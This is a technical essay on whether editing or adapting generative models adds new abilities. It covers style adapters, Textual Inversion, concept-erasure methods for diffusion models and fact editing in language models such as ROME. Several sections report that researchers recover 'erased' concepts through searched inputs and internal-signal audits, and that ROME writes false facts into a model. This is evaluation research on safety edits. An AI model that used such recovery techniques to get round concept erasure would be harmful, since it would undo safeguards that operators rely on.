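StyleAligned copies the style of a reference image without training any weights. Hertz, Voynov and colleagues (2023), in *Style Aligned Image Generation via Shared Attention*, describe how it does this in the self-attention layers of a diffusion model, which let different parts of an image influence each other. For each location, such a layer computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the location's query with every key, and the better a key matches, the more of the corresponding value the location receives. (The layer computes these keys and values afresh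 for each image, and they are not the stored pairs of the horse edit.)

Normally, all the keys and values come from the image in progress. StyleAligned adds those of the reference image:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\hat{Q}_t\,[K_r;\hat{K}_t]^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)[V_r; V_t],$$

where $t$ stands for the new image, $r$ for the reference, and $d$ for the length of a key. The hats mean that the method has rescaled the new image's queries and keys to the same average and spread as the reference's. Without this step too little of the reference gets through. A mountain can then take on some of the values that the layer computed for a guitar in papercut style.

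But the model computes $V_r$ with its existing weights, and its later layers still have to turn the mixture into a picture. Stable Diffusion can represent papercuts and thick paint because its training images contained them, while Blank Canvas Diffusion learned only what helps to tell photographs apart. StyleAligned can give the later layers a feature map they have never received, but it can't train them to draw brushstrokes.

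The style scores fit this explanation. Ren and colleagues ran one comparison with all 17 artists and another with five. The five-artist comparison also included StyleID, another method that trains no weights.

| Method | Artists | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Blank Canvas Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleAligned | 17 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| StyleAligned | 5 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| StyleID | 5 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Adapter | 5 | 0.21 | 0.35 |

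People also preferred StyleAligned on Stable Diffusion to the adapter on Blank Canvas Diffusion, choosing the adapter only 31.5% of the time. On a base model trained without art, both training-free methods lost more than half their score. StyleID seems to have left the pictures mostly unchanged, since its score for keeping the content rose from 0.40 to 0.63.

StyleAligned and StyleID each use a single painting, while the adapter trains on about 15. This disadvantage is the same on both base models, so it doesn't explain the drop. General weakness in Blank Canvas Diffusion may explain part of it, since that model was trained on 9 million images against Stable Diffusion's 600 million, with less than a tenth of the computing time. It can't fully explain the drop, because the adapter scored higher on Blank Canvas Diffusion than on Stable Diffusion. A proper control would be a third model trained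 on the same photographs plus the removed art.

StyleAligned was built for models that separate attention within the image from attention to the prompt. Newer models combine the two, so *AlignedGen* (2025) redesigns the attention sharing for them.

### Could paintings have slipped through?

One of the researchers looked through 10,000 random images from the filtered collection and found no paintings, while an unfiltered sample of the same size had contained 36. By the $3/n$ rule, up to roughly 2,700 paintings could still remain among the 9.11 million images.

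The check also found 71 images with other art, about 0.7% of the sample (the main text gives 72). Most were sculptures, logos and installations, but three were drawings. If the sample is typical, the model trained on around 65,000 images containing some art, perhaps including a few thousand drawings. So although the model was trained on photographs, it had some exposure to art.

An adapter can learn a style from nine paintings, but it trains only on paintings, while the few thousand left after filtering would make up at most one in 3,300 of the base model's training images. They would also be poor examples, since a painting got through both filters only if its caption didn't mention art and its CLIP score for art was below the threshold. Many were probably small pictures on a wall. They are very unlikely to have included enough Hokusai, Pollock and Lichtenstein to teach the model all three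 styles.

A similar experiment shows that a model can still draw withheld content after a machine filters its training data. Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Pristine Models*, chose 11 categories to withhold from a large collection of captioned web images, including weapons and copyrighted characters. A multimodal language model selected the images to remove, about 38% of the total. When prompted for the withheld things, a model trained on the remaining images drew them in 5.87% of cases, compared with 56.42% for a model trained on all the images.

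Missed images or a lenient judge could explain those cases, since another language model decided whether each picture counted. In a second test, Sundara Rajan and colleagues used ImageNet, where every photograph already has a class label. Models trained without the withheld classes drew them in at most 2% of attempts. This suggests that missed images in the web collection explain the earlier cases, although the second test also used a different judge.

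### Searching for Van Gogh with a new word

Ren and colleagues used Textual Inversion to find out what the model can draw, which checking the data can't show. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) originally designed the method, in *An Image is Worth One Word*, to let a user ask a text-to-image model for a particular object, such as their own teapot, by giving it three to five photographs of the object.

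A text encoder first replaces each word or piece of a word in the prompt with a vector, called its embedding. Textual Inversion invents a word and searches for an embedding $v$ that makes the frozen model reconstruct the photographs:

$$v_* = \arg\min_v\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c(y_v)) \rVert^2.$$

Here $x_t$ is a photograph's latent with noise added at step $t$, and $c(y_v)$ is the encoding of a neutral prompt such as "a photo of" followed by the new word. The loss is the same as in ordinary training, but only $v$ changes. Afterwards the user can use the word in other prompts, for example to ask for an oil painting of the teapot.

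Textual Inversion applies latent projection to prompts. It can extend the model's range if only the embeddings of real words count as permitted inputs, but not if any vector does, because the model could already draw the object from some vector. The distinction matters in practice because, when Gal and colleagues asked people to describe objects in up to 30 words, the model still missed details, such as the colour pattern of a teapot, that a single new embedding captured.

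A failed search is therefore evidence that the frozen model can't generate something. Ren and colleagues ran the search with the same paintings they had used for their Van Gogh adapter. It produced images in his style on Stable Diffusion but not on Blank Canvas Diffusion. This failure is better evidence than the failed search for the warped cat, because the same method succeeded on a model known to have the style.

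The evidence still covers only one artist and consists of pictures without scores. Stable Diffusion is also an imperfect control, because its search goes through CLIP's text encoder, while the search with Blank Canvas Diffusion goes through BERT. It would help to know whether Textual Inversion can teach Blank Canvas Diffusion an ordinary teapot. Ren and colleagues did teach the model a particular barn, but they used DreamBooth, which changes the model's weights.

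Textual Inversion also has limits on models trained on plenty of art. *Adversarial Concept Distillation for One-Step Diffusion Personalization* (2025) says that changing weights gives richer and more faithful results than adding new words, and *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) says that fine-tuning achieves high fidelity but takes much more compute. So Textual Inversion's search could miss a style that the model can barely draw.

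Despite these gaps, this is the best evidence so far of a new component. The model's original training data contained few or no paintings, searching the frozen model's prompts didn't find the style, and two methods that borrow a style without training largely failed. Training a few extra weights on paintings produced the style.

### What the photographs contribute

Ren and colleagues suggest that natural images may already carry the foundations of visual style. They base this on data attribution, which estimates which training images most influenced an output. They listed the top five for several generated pictures. All five were paintings for a picture in Picasso's style, but the top-ranked images were photographs for one in Matisse's style and one in Lichtenstein's.

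This evidence is weak because the method is approximate and doesn't separate style from subject. Photographs of streets should have some influence on a picture of a street in any style, including Matisse's. The photographs also outnumber an artist's paintings by about 400,000 to one, so some of them will closely match almost any scene.

The model's design provides better evidence that photographs contain the edges, textures and patches of flat colour needed for painting. The adapter changes the denoising network but not the compressor, so every brushstroke in the finished picture comes from a decoder that learned to draw pixels from about 220,000 filtered photographs. If those elements had been missing from the photographs, the decoder could not have drawn the strokes, however good the adapter was.

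The failed search for Van Gogh and the drop in StyleAligned's scores are evidence that the adapter does not merely select a style the photograph-only model already has. The base model supplies small visual elements and a knowledge of scenes, and the paintings show how to put the elements together. Whether the result is a new component or a new combination depends on whether a component means a whole style or a single stroke.

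Ren and colleagues add that photographs also involve artistic choices, such as framing and lighting. Art and non-art therefore can't be cleanly separated, but a well-lit photograph of a field is still very different from a Van Gogh.

### Models with something deliberately left out

To arrive at painting by itself, the photograph-only model would have had to generalise beyond its data. Small synthetic experiments can test this kind of generalisation without the risk of stray images, because the researchers generate every training picture. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained diffusion models from scratch on simple shapes. One model learned to draw circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels, given the radius as a number. It drew unseen radii between those limits correctly 96.8% of the time. Beyond them, it succeeded up to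 24 pixels and failed from 27. Training on eight times as many images within the same limits didn't extend this range.

The results for rotation are odder. Sethi and colleagues trained ten models on arrows at angles from 45 to 315 degrees, changing only the random starting point. Four of them could draw arrows at all the missing angles, to within two degrees on average. Three others made large errors near zero, the angle furthest from the training data. So two models with the same design and training data can differ in what they can draw, and we couldn't predict a model's exact range even if we knew everything in its training set.

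These are tiny models of circles and arrows, and a painting style can't be adjusted as a single number. Still, the results make it less likely that a model trained on photographs would produce cubist paintings without outside examples.

New combinations are easier if the training data covers enough combinations. Sethi and colleagues found that training on many combinations of properties, with few examples of each, works better than training on few combinations with many examples of each. In *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026), accuracy on unseen combinations fell as the researchers withheld more of them, and it fell most for the relative positions of objects.

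A model can also apply a property to things that never had it in training. In a small test by Sundara Rajan and colleagues, the handwritten digits 0 to 4 were always thin in the training data, while 5 to 9 could be thin or thick. Their model handled thickness in one set of weights and digit identity in another, and it could draw a thick 4. In a larger test, models generated dogs made of materials such as bronze, which are rare in pictures of dogs but common elsewhere in ImageNet. A model trained only on the dog classes scored 0.69 for similarity to a reference picture. The model with separate weights, which had also learned from the other classes, scored 0.74, close to the 0.77 of an ordinary model trained on everything.

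The painting adapters rely on the same kind of transfer. Ren and colleagues trained one on ten works by Camille Pissarro and prompted it for a silver and black sports motorcycle. Pissarro died in 1903, so his works could supply only the painting style, and the motorcycle had to come from the photographs.

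## Erasing a concept from a text-to-image model

Ren and colleagues made a model that couldn't imitate Van Gogh by keeping paintings out of its training data. Stable Diffusion has already learned his style, and retraining it on filtered data takes a lot of computing time and isn't very thorough. Stable Diffusion 2.0 took 150,000 hours of graphics-card time to train on a collection filtered to remove explicit images. Yet in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) counted 417 images with exposed body parts in its output for 4,703 test prompts, against 796 for version 1.4.

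Concept erasure edits the finished model instead. A concept can be an object, an artist's style or a character. After a successful edit to erase French horns, the model no longer draws one when asked. The edit may have left the model unable to generate French horns, or it may only have made them rare.

### Training a model to steer away

Gandikota and colleagues call their method Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD. It aims for the distribution

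$$P_{\text{new}}(x) \propto \frac{P(x)}{P(c \mid x)^{\eta}},$$

where $P(x)$ is the original model's distribution over images, $P(c \mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ shows the concept $c$, and $\eta$ sets the strength. This is the slider formula with only an unwanted attribute in it, so the target is again a re-weighting, with $w(x) = P(c \mid x)^{-\eta}$.

Suppose that 1% of the model's images contain a French horn, and that $P(c \mid x)$ is 0.9 for those images and 0.001 for all others. At $\eta = 1$ the weights are 1.11 and 1,000, respectively, and the share of images with a French horn falls from one in 100 to about one in 89,000. No finite $\eta$ reduces this share to zero, so even a model that matched the target perfectly could still generate every French horn image that the original could.

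A diffusion model doesn't compute the probability of an image, but its noise predictions indicate how to change a noisy image to make it more probable. This is the gradient of the log probability. Bayes' rule gives $P(c \mid x) = P(x \mid c)P(c)/P(x)$. Taking logarithms and then gradients removes the constants, which leaves

$$\nabla \log P_{\text{new}}(x) = \nabla \log P(x) - \eta\,\big[\nabla \log P(x \mid c) - \nabla \log P(x)\big].$$

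Replacing each gradient with the matching noise prediction gives the training target:

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(x_t, c) \leftarrow \epsilon(x_t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon(x_t)\big].$$

The bracketed term is what the prompt adds to the prediction. Ordinary guidance increases this difference, while ESD reverses it. If the original model predicts 0.2 at some point without a prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "French horn", the edited model learns to predict −0.1 for that prompt. Training takes 1,000 steps. It needs no pictures of horns, because the edited model generates its own partly denoised images from the prompt and a frozen copy of the original supplies both predictions.

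The effect depends on which weights the training changes. The prompt enters the network through the cross-attention layers. A version called ESD-x changes only these layers and removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt contains his name. ESD-u changes the other layers and also removes aspects of his style from pictures in the style of other artists.

In 2023, Gandikota and colleagues wrote that ESD removes a concept permanently and that even a user who has the weights can't get around it. Researchers have since recovered erased concepts from models edited with ESD and several other methods.

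### Redirecting a word

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, need no training steps. Their method, UCE, changes only the cross-attention matrices that process the text. One matrix turns a word's embedding $c$ into a vector that determines which parts of the image respond to the word, and another determines what those parts receive. UCE replaces each old matrix $W_{\text{old}}$ with the $W$ that minimizes

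$$\sum_{i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\, c_j \rVert^2,$$

where $E$ lists the concepts to edit, $v_i^*$ is the new output for each, and $P$ lists the concepts to protect. As with the hats, this is a least-squares problem, and its solution is

$$W = \Big(\sum_{i \in E} v_i^* c_i^T + \sum_{j \in P} W_{\text{old}}\, c_j c_j^T\Big)\Big(\sum_{i \in E} c_i c_i^T + \sum_{j \in P} c_j c_j^T\Big)^{-1}.$$

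Unlike the hat edit, UCE treats the request as one more error to keep small, and the user names the concepts to protect.

To erase the painter Kelly McKernan's style, one sets $v^* = W_{\text{old}}\,c_*$, where $c_*$ is the embedding of "art". Her name then has nearly the same effect as the word "art". The edit is designed to redirect her name and doesn't target the model's ability to paint in her style, since it leaves all the other weights unchanged, including those that turn a half-finished image into brushwork.

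The redirection works very well on ordinary prompts. For each of ten kinds of object, Gandikota and colleagues generated 500 images and counted how many an image classifier recognised. UCE reduced the average share recognised from 78.2% to 2.6% for erased objects, while the share for the other objects went from 78.2% to 79.8%. ESD-u reduced the shares to 12.6% for erased objects and 63.2% for the others. It did worst on churches, where it often removed the crosses and tinted windows but kept the building.

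UCE can erase about 100 artists before image quality suffers. When UCE erased 500 artists and protected another 500, the FID rose from 14.5 to 72.4, and the images no longer matched their prompts well. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that a model needs a critical mass of artists to generate images in general. A simpler explanation is that this model's text embeddings have only 768 numbers, so a matrix can't change its response to 500 overlapping names while keeping its response to everything else the same.

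### Balancing women and men

The same formula can also change proportions. Stable Diffusion showed a woman in only 6% of its images for "CEO". To change this, Gandikota and colleagues set the new output to

$$v^* = W_{\text{old}}\,(c + \alpha_1 a_1 + \alpha_2 a_2),$$

where $c$ is the embedding of the profession, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are those of "male" and "female", and the $\alpha$s are adjustable strengths. Their program generates test images, has CLIP sort them by gender, adjusts the strengths and repeats. Once a profession is within 5% of the target, it moves to the protected list, so that later edits don't upset it.

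They report the deviation $\Delta = |0.5 - p|/0.5$, where $p$ is the share of one gender in 250 images. The table converts this to the share of the less common gender, $(1-\Delta)/2$.

| Profession | $\Delta$ before | $\Delta$ after | Less common gender, before | Less common gender, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 0.87 | 0.28 | 6.5% | 36% |
| Construction worker | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0% | 47% |
| Developer | 0.90 | 0.51 | 5% | 24.5% |
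| Counselor | 0.06 | 0.40 | 47% | 30% |
| Average of 35 professions | 0.67 | 0.22 | 16.5% | 39% |

For CEOs, the edit is clearly re-weighting. The unedited model already drew some women, and if they are still the less common gender, giving those images a weight of about 8 would produce the same proportions. The edit can also make a balanced profession less balanced, as it did for counselors.

The construction worker case is harder to classify, because none of the images before the edit showed the less common gender. Zero in 250 images is still consistent with a rate of up to 1.2%. Even a true rate of zero would apply only to the prompt "construction worker". The model could presumably draw a woman on a building site when the prompt asked for one. If the permitted inputs include every prompt, such images were already in the model's range, and the edit made them available under a shorter prompt.

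A later method, from *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), makes this more explicit by setting the new output for a profession to a weighted mean of the outputs for "male" and "female" followed by the profession's name. It does about as well as UCE when editing many professions at once and better when editing one at a time.

Balancing one phrase doesn't balance others that contain it. In the unedited model, "person" gave 50% men and "successful person" gave 88%.

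### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways an edit could stop a model from drawing a concept. In avoidance, the prompt no longer guides the model towards the concept, though the model could still draw it. In destruction, the prompt guides the model as before, but the concept has become improbable under any prompt, so the model draws something similar instead.

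They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, with ten objects and three painting styles. Besides ESD-x, ESD-u and UCE, they tested four others:

- Gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at the concept.
- Task Vector trains a copy to get better at the concept and then moves the original weights the opposite way.
- STEREO trains against prompts that still produce the concept.
- RECE repeats a closed-form edit similar to UCE's.

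Lu and colleagues tested the edited models with ordinary prompts, inputs found by search, visual context and changes to the sampling process. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept in one test of each of the first three kinds. It also shows how well the models still drew unrelated concepts.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Searched inputs | Visual context | Unrelated concepts |
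|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |

All seven methods look successful with ordinary prompts. The other tests suggest that UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u work by avoidance and gradient ascent works by destruction. Task Vector is close to gradient ascent in these columns, but it still completed recognisable Van Gogh paintings in another visual test. STEREO resisted searched inputs better than it resisted visual context. RECE scored only 7.2% on a different input search, so it could have been misclassified on the basis of a single test. In Lu and colleagues' interpretation, most existing methods work by avoidance.

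The replacement images provide further evidence. As the edit gets stronger, models edited with gradient ascent or Task Vector tend to settle on one replacement for the concept, as if the prompt were still guiding them. The ESD models generate varied images, much as they would without a prompt. The similarity scores are consistent with this. Images from gradient ascent matched the erased concept's name better than UCE's did (a CLIP score of 24.3 against 22.4), even though the classifier recognised the concept in them less often.

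Some of the apparent destruction may be general damage. The unedited model scored 78% on the concepts before erasure, while the model edited with gradient ascent scored only 52.2% on concepts it was meant to preserve. A model that has become worse at drawing most things will also fail more tests for the erased concept. Even destruction without general damage might leave the concept within the range of what the model can generate, because the mechanism is defined by a lower likelihood. In the published abstract, Lu and colleagues describe the mechanism only as "potentially removing it entirely".

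### Newer evaluations

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) audited six erasure methods on 13 concepts. They changed each edited model's internal signals, using information from the original model, and measured how often the concept returned. With the best settings, bicycles returned in every test image for four of the five methods tested on them. Monet's style never returned under any of the six methods, and Van Gogh's returned in at most 15% of images. Random changes of the same size mostly had little effect.

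These results don't establish that the edits delete Monet's style but only hide bicycles. The detector recognised Monet's style in just 47% of the unedited model's images, so it may have missed some recoveries. Shi and colleagues also reported the better of two settings for each case after seeing the test results, which makes the recovery rates look higher.

A more basic problem with using this audit to measure the range is that the added signals carry information about bicycles. A returning bicycle therefore shows that the later layers can still draw one from the right feature map. In the notation for GANs, this is evidence about the range of $f$, not of $G$. Shi and colleagues similarly describe their audit as a measure of how the model responds to a supplied direction. Some images contained only textures or parts of the concept. The natural control would be a model that never learned about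 bicycles, but signals from one network don't carry over to a separately trained one.

*Beyond Prompt Attacks* (2026) measures how deeply an edit removes a concept as a barrier in nats, a logarithmic unit, with higher numbers meaning deeper removal. Across 31 edited models, the average was 257.6 for ESD, 145.9 for UCE and 4.2 for Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the model during generation without changing its weights. So although ESD and UCE both seem to work mainly by avoidance, ESD makes the concept harder to reach. RECE scored close to ESD even though it has a closed-form solution like UCE's, so depth doesn't depend only on whether the edit uses training.

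Estimates of how much erasure harms a model's other outputs depend on the metric. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports that SAeUron, a method that suppresses selected features during generation, achieved a perfect erasure score, but its general CLIP score was 14.07, compared with 25.75 for the unedited model. STEREO achieved 96.33% erasure with a CLIP score of 24.74, only about one point below the unedited model, but it was among the most damaging methods when Lu and colleagues counted recognisable objects.

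Success rates also vary. In *M-ErasureBench* (2025), the erased concept still appeared for 26.5% of ordinary prompts with ESD and 18.5% with UCE, down from 96.1% before erasure. These failure rates are several times higher than those of Lu and colleagues, presumably because the prompts, concepts and detectors differ. *eval-unlearn* (2026) provides a common framework for such comparisons.

### What a drop in frequency shows

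The classifier recognised a French horn in 99.6% of images before UCE erased the concept, and in none of 500 images afterwards. By the $3/n$ rule, the rate for that prompt is now below about 0.6%, if the classifier misses nothing. This large drop is useful to anyone who wants the model to stop drawing horns on request. But the test covered only one prompt, while the model's range covers every permitted input, so the result doesn't show whether other inputs can still produce a horn.

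A model that never learned a concept can draw it about as rarely as a model that had it erased. The ImageNet models of Sundara Rajan and colleagues drew withheld classes in at most 2% of attempts, close to UCE's 2.6%. The difference appears only in harder tests. The search for Van Gogh failed on the photograph-only model, while a similar search brought back concepts erased by UCE in 71.2% of images. UCE and ESD-x therefore make a concept less frequent mostly by changing what a prompt produces, and the range of images the model can generate has probably shrunk very little.

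It is still unclear whether gradient ascent deletes the concept. Its low scores could mean that the concept is gone, that it is very rare, or that the tests missed it. A useful comparison would be a model trained on the same data without the concept. If the edited model matched it on every test, including those on unrelated concepts, that would be good evidence of deletion. None of the seven methods Lu and colleagues compared involves retraining without the concept.

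## Writing new facts into a language model

Erasing Kelly McKernan's style from an image model made the artist's name act like the word "art" and left the rest of the model alone. A similar edit can make a language model generate text as if a landmark stood in another city. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced such an edit, called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Its best-known example moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome.

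The example is useful for judging whether an edit adds new content. The statement is false, so the training text is very unlikely to have presented it as a fact, though many travel itineraries must mention both the tower and the city. If the edit works, it links two subjects that the unedited model could already write about at length, much as the horse edit linked a helmet to a horse's head.

### A name as the key, a city as the value

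Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token and updates these vectors layer by layer. Each layer has an attention part, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. The MLP multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. ROME treats this second matrix as a table of keys and values.

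The key $k_*$ is the vector that enters the second matrix at the last token of "Eiffel Tower", in one middle layer. The vector depends a little on the words before the name, so Meng and colleagues had the model write 50 random openings of 2 to 10 tokens, then added the name after each one and averaged the resulting vectors. They chose the layer with a method called causal tracing, but researchers dispute whether it finds the right layer.

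The value takes more work, because there is no helmet to copy from another picture. Meng and colleagues freeze the weights, replace the MLP's output at that token with a trial vector $z$, and adjust $z$ by gradient steps to minimize

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o^* \mid x_j + p)\; +\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\big\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big).$$

Here $p$ is a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", $o^*$ is "Rome", $x_j$ is a random opening, and $P_z$ is the model's prediction with $z$ in place. The first term makes "Rome" more probable. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Its prompt $p'$ is "The Eiffel Tower is a", so it discourages values of $z$ that make the model describe the tower as a different kind of thing.

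Once the key and value are known, the formula from the horse edit gives the new weights without a numerical search, because the key comes after the nonlinear step and the matrix only multiplies it. The statistics of the keys, $C$, come from a sample of Wikipedia text.

As with the hat, the later layers never change. They must already have been able to produce "Rome" from the right vector, because the search found that vector while all the weights were frozen.

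### What the tower's new address changed

On their project page, Meng and colleagues demonstrate an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. Given a prompt about travelling to the tower from Berlin, the edited model continued as if the tower were in Rome. Given a prompt about nearby sights, it suggested places in Rome before naming the city. *But is it really in Rome?*, an early critique on the forum LessWrong, quotes an edited model that puts the tower across from St Peter's Basilica.

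To measure such edits, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine" (he was a physicist). Each comes with two rewordings and ten prompts about similar subjects for which the old answer is correct and should stay. If a statement moves a sight out of Paris, for example, these prompts would be about other sights in Paris. The table gives results for 7,500 statements on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. An edit succeeds in the first two columns if the false answer becomes more probable than the true one, and in the last column if the true answer remains more probable. MEND is an earlier method in which a second network is trained to predict useful weight changes.

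| Method | Edited statement | Rewordings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Every method in the table can produce the edited statement. ROME also does well on rewordings and on leaving similar subjects unchanged, while the other methods either fail on many rewordings or spread the new answer to similar subjects.

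These scores compare only two answers, so a success doesn't mean that the model would give the false one. The size of the change is more informative. Before the edit, the true answer led the false one by 4.8 percentage points on average. After it, the false answer led by 97.9 points on the edited statement and by 62.7 on rewordings. In a separate test, 15 volunteers compared texts from models edited with 50 facts. They chose ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact 1.8 times as often as they chose the text from capped fine-tuning, but they also found ROME's text somewhat less fluent.

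The edit works in one direction only. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need two separate edits. This is because the first edit changes the model's response to the Space Needle's key, and a prompt that mentions only Seattle doesn't contain that key.

Later methods have superseded these results. MEMIT, the direct successor to ROME, changes many facts at once instead of one at a time. The more recent AlphaEdit restricts the weight change to directions that should leave other stored facts unchanged. Researchers have also moved to larger models and harder tests, which have lowered the scores of both old and new methods.

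### Could the unedited model have written it?

A language model gives every permitted string some probability, so it could already generate the sentence about Rome before the edit. Suppose "Rome" had a probability of 0.1% after the prompt and has 98% after the edit. Giving "Rome" a weight of about 49,000 would have the same effect. For this one prompt, the edit is therefore a re-weighting, as is any other change to the probabilities of the next word.

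Any argument that an edit does more than re-weight what the model already generates has to rest on longer texts, such as the directions from Berlin. A simple way to test whether the unedited model could already write those texts is to state the false fact in the prompt and see whether the model works out the rest.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, ran this comparison as part of a larger test. They wanted to know whether an edited fact brings its consequences with it, which they call ripple effects. For example, if an edit gives the musician Prince an extra sibling called Nicholas Carminowe, several other answers should change and some should not. They tested six kinds:

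- Logical consequences: Nicholas should now have Prince as a sibling.
- Facts about the new object: the professions of Prince's siblings should include that of Nicholas.
- Facts that lead to the subject: the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, should include Nicholas.
- Other names: Prince Roger Nelson should have the same new sibling.
- Existing answers: Tyka Nelson should still be a sibling.
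- Other properties: Prince's mother should stay the same.

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked, and only questions whose original answers the model had known. Even so, the average accuracy of MEND, ROME and MEMIT ranged from 38% to 66%, depending on the model and the set of facts. The edited models did well on questions that used another name for the subject, but much worse on questions about logical consequences of the edit, especially for well-known subjects. On GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on logical consequences for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because more facts depend on a popular subject.

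Editing one fact about a subject can damage what the model knows about the subject's other properties. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored only 37.6% on questions about these properties, all of which the unedited model had answered correctly. Questions about Prince's mother and Prince's siblings, for example, both go through Prince's key, so an edit meant for one can easily disturb the other. CounterFact misses this damage because it checks similar subjects, which have different keys.

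Cohen and colleagues also tested prompting alone, leaving the model unedited and starting the prompt with "Imagine that" followed by the new fact. On randomly chosen facts, this method scored 82.5% with the seven-billion-weight LLaMA model, against 48.7% for ROME. With GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, the scores were 81.0% and 58.3%. The gap is large, although the two methods were not tested on exactly the same questions, because each score leaves out the edits that failed with that method.

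So the unedited model could already work out most of the consequences of a new fact when the prompt stated it. If any prompt is allowed, that model could probably easily write about an Eiffel Tower in Rome, just as Stable Diffusion could presumably draw a woman on a building site when asked. The edited model can write such texts without the fact in the prompt, but less reliably than the unedited model can with it.

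Failed edits usually still changed the model's answer. In a sample of 200 questions that LLaMA got wrong after a ROME edit, it gave the old answer in 20.5% of cases, a non-answer such as "unknown" or "a mystery" in 45%, and another wrong answer or unrelated text in 34.5%.

### Edits in ordinary use

Most published success rates are measured with teacher forcing, which helps the model. At each step, the tester feeds in the correct beginning of the answer and checks only the next token. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola", the model receives "Horacio" before it has to produce the rest, even if it would have got that name wrong. The test also stops at the length of the correct answer, so it ignores whatever the model would write next.

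In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected questions that models had answered wrongly and used six methods to write in the correct answers. They then let the edited models respond freely to a prompt with instructions, and another language model judged the responses. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the average success rate was 38.5%, compared with about 96% under the usual test.

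Two memory-based methods, GRACE and WISE, lower that average with scores of 1.2% and 21.6%. ROME did better, though its success rate on the newer Llama-3-8b fell from 98.7% to 69.1%. In a controlled comparison on 3,000 questions with no instructions in the prompt, ROME scored 95.4% when the testers cut the response at the right length and 47.8% when the model decided where to stop. One edited model correctly answered a question about the first Nobel Prize in physics with "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. In such cases the edit inserted the answer but also disrupted the text that followed. How much that matters depends on whether the question is what the model can produce or whether anybody would want to use it.

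Making many edits in a row is much more destructive. After 1,000 single edits, ROME scored 0.1% on all three models that Yang and colleagues tested, and at most 2.8% on unrelated questions. ROME was built to study single facts, but MEMIT did no better when it wrote the facts one by one. MEMIT worked best with all 1,000 in a single batch, though no method reached 30% in that batch test on Llama-3-8b. Sequential edits probably fail because each one slightly changes the response to overlapping keys, and these changes add up.

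*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) also reports that existing methods often do well under teacher forcing but much worse when the model has to continue from its own output. Tests of side effects have problems too. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) includes scores for an unedited Llama-3-8B model. On one measure of accuracy, it scored 35.7% on about half of the prompts and zero on the rest, so a low score after an edit doesn't show that the edit did any harm.

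### A new fact or a favoured word

When ROME searches for a value vector, its only criterion is that the model outputs "Rome" next. A vector could do this by encoding that the tower is in Rome, or just by making the word "Rome" more likely whenever the tower comes up. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) suspected the second and tested for it in nine successors of ROME, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

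In one example, an edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. Liu and colleagues gave the edited model the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". A model that had learned the new fact should rarely continue with "English". Llama-3-8B, edited with each of nine methods and tested on questions from an extended version of CounterFact, gave the new answer in 96% to 98% of cases after the ordinary prompt and in 67% to 77% after the negated one. Editing in a negated statement, such as "is not English", also made the models answer "English" to the ordinary question most of the time.

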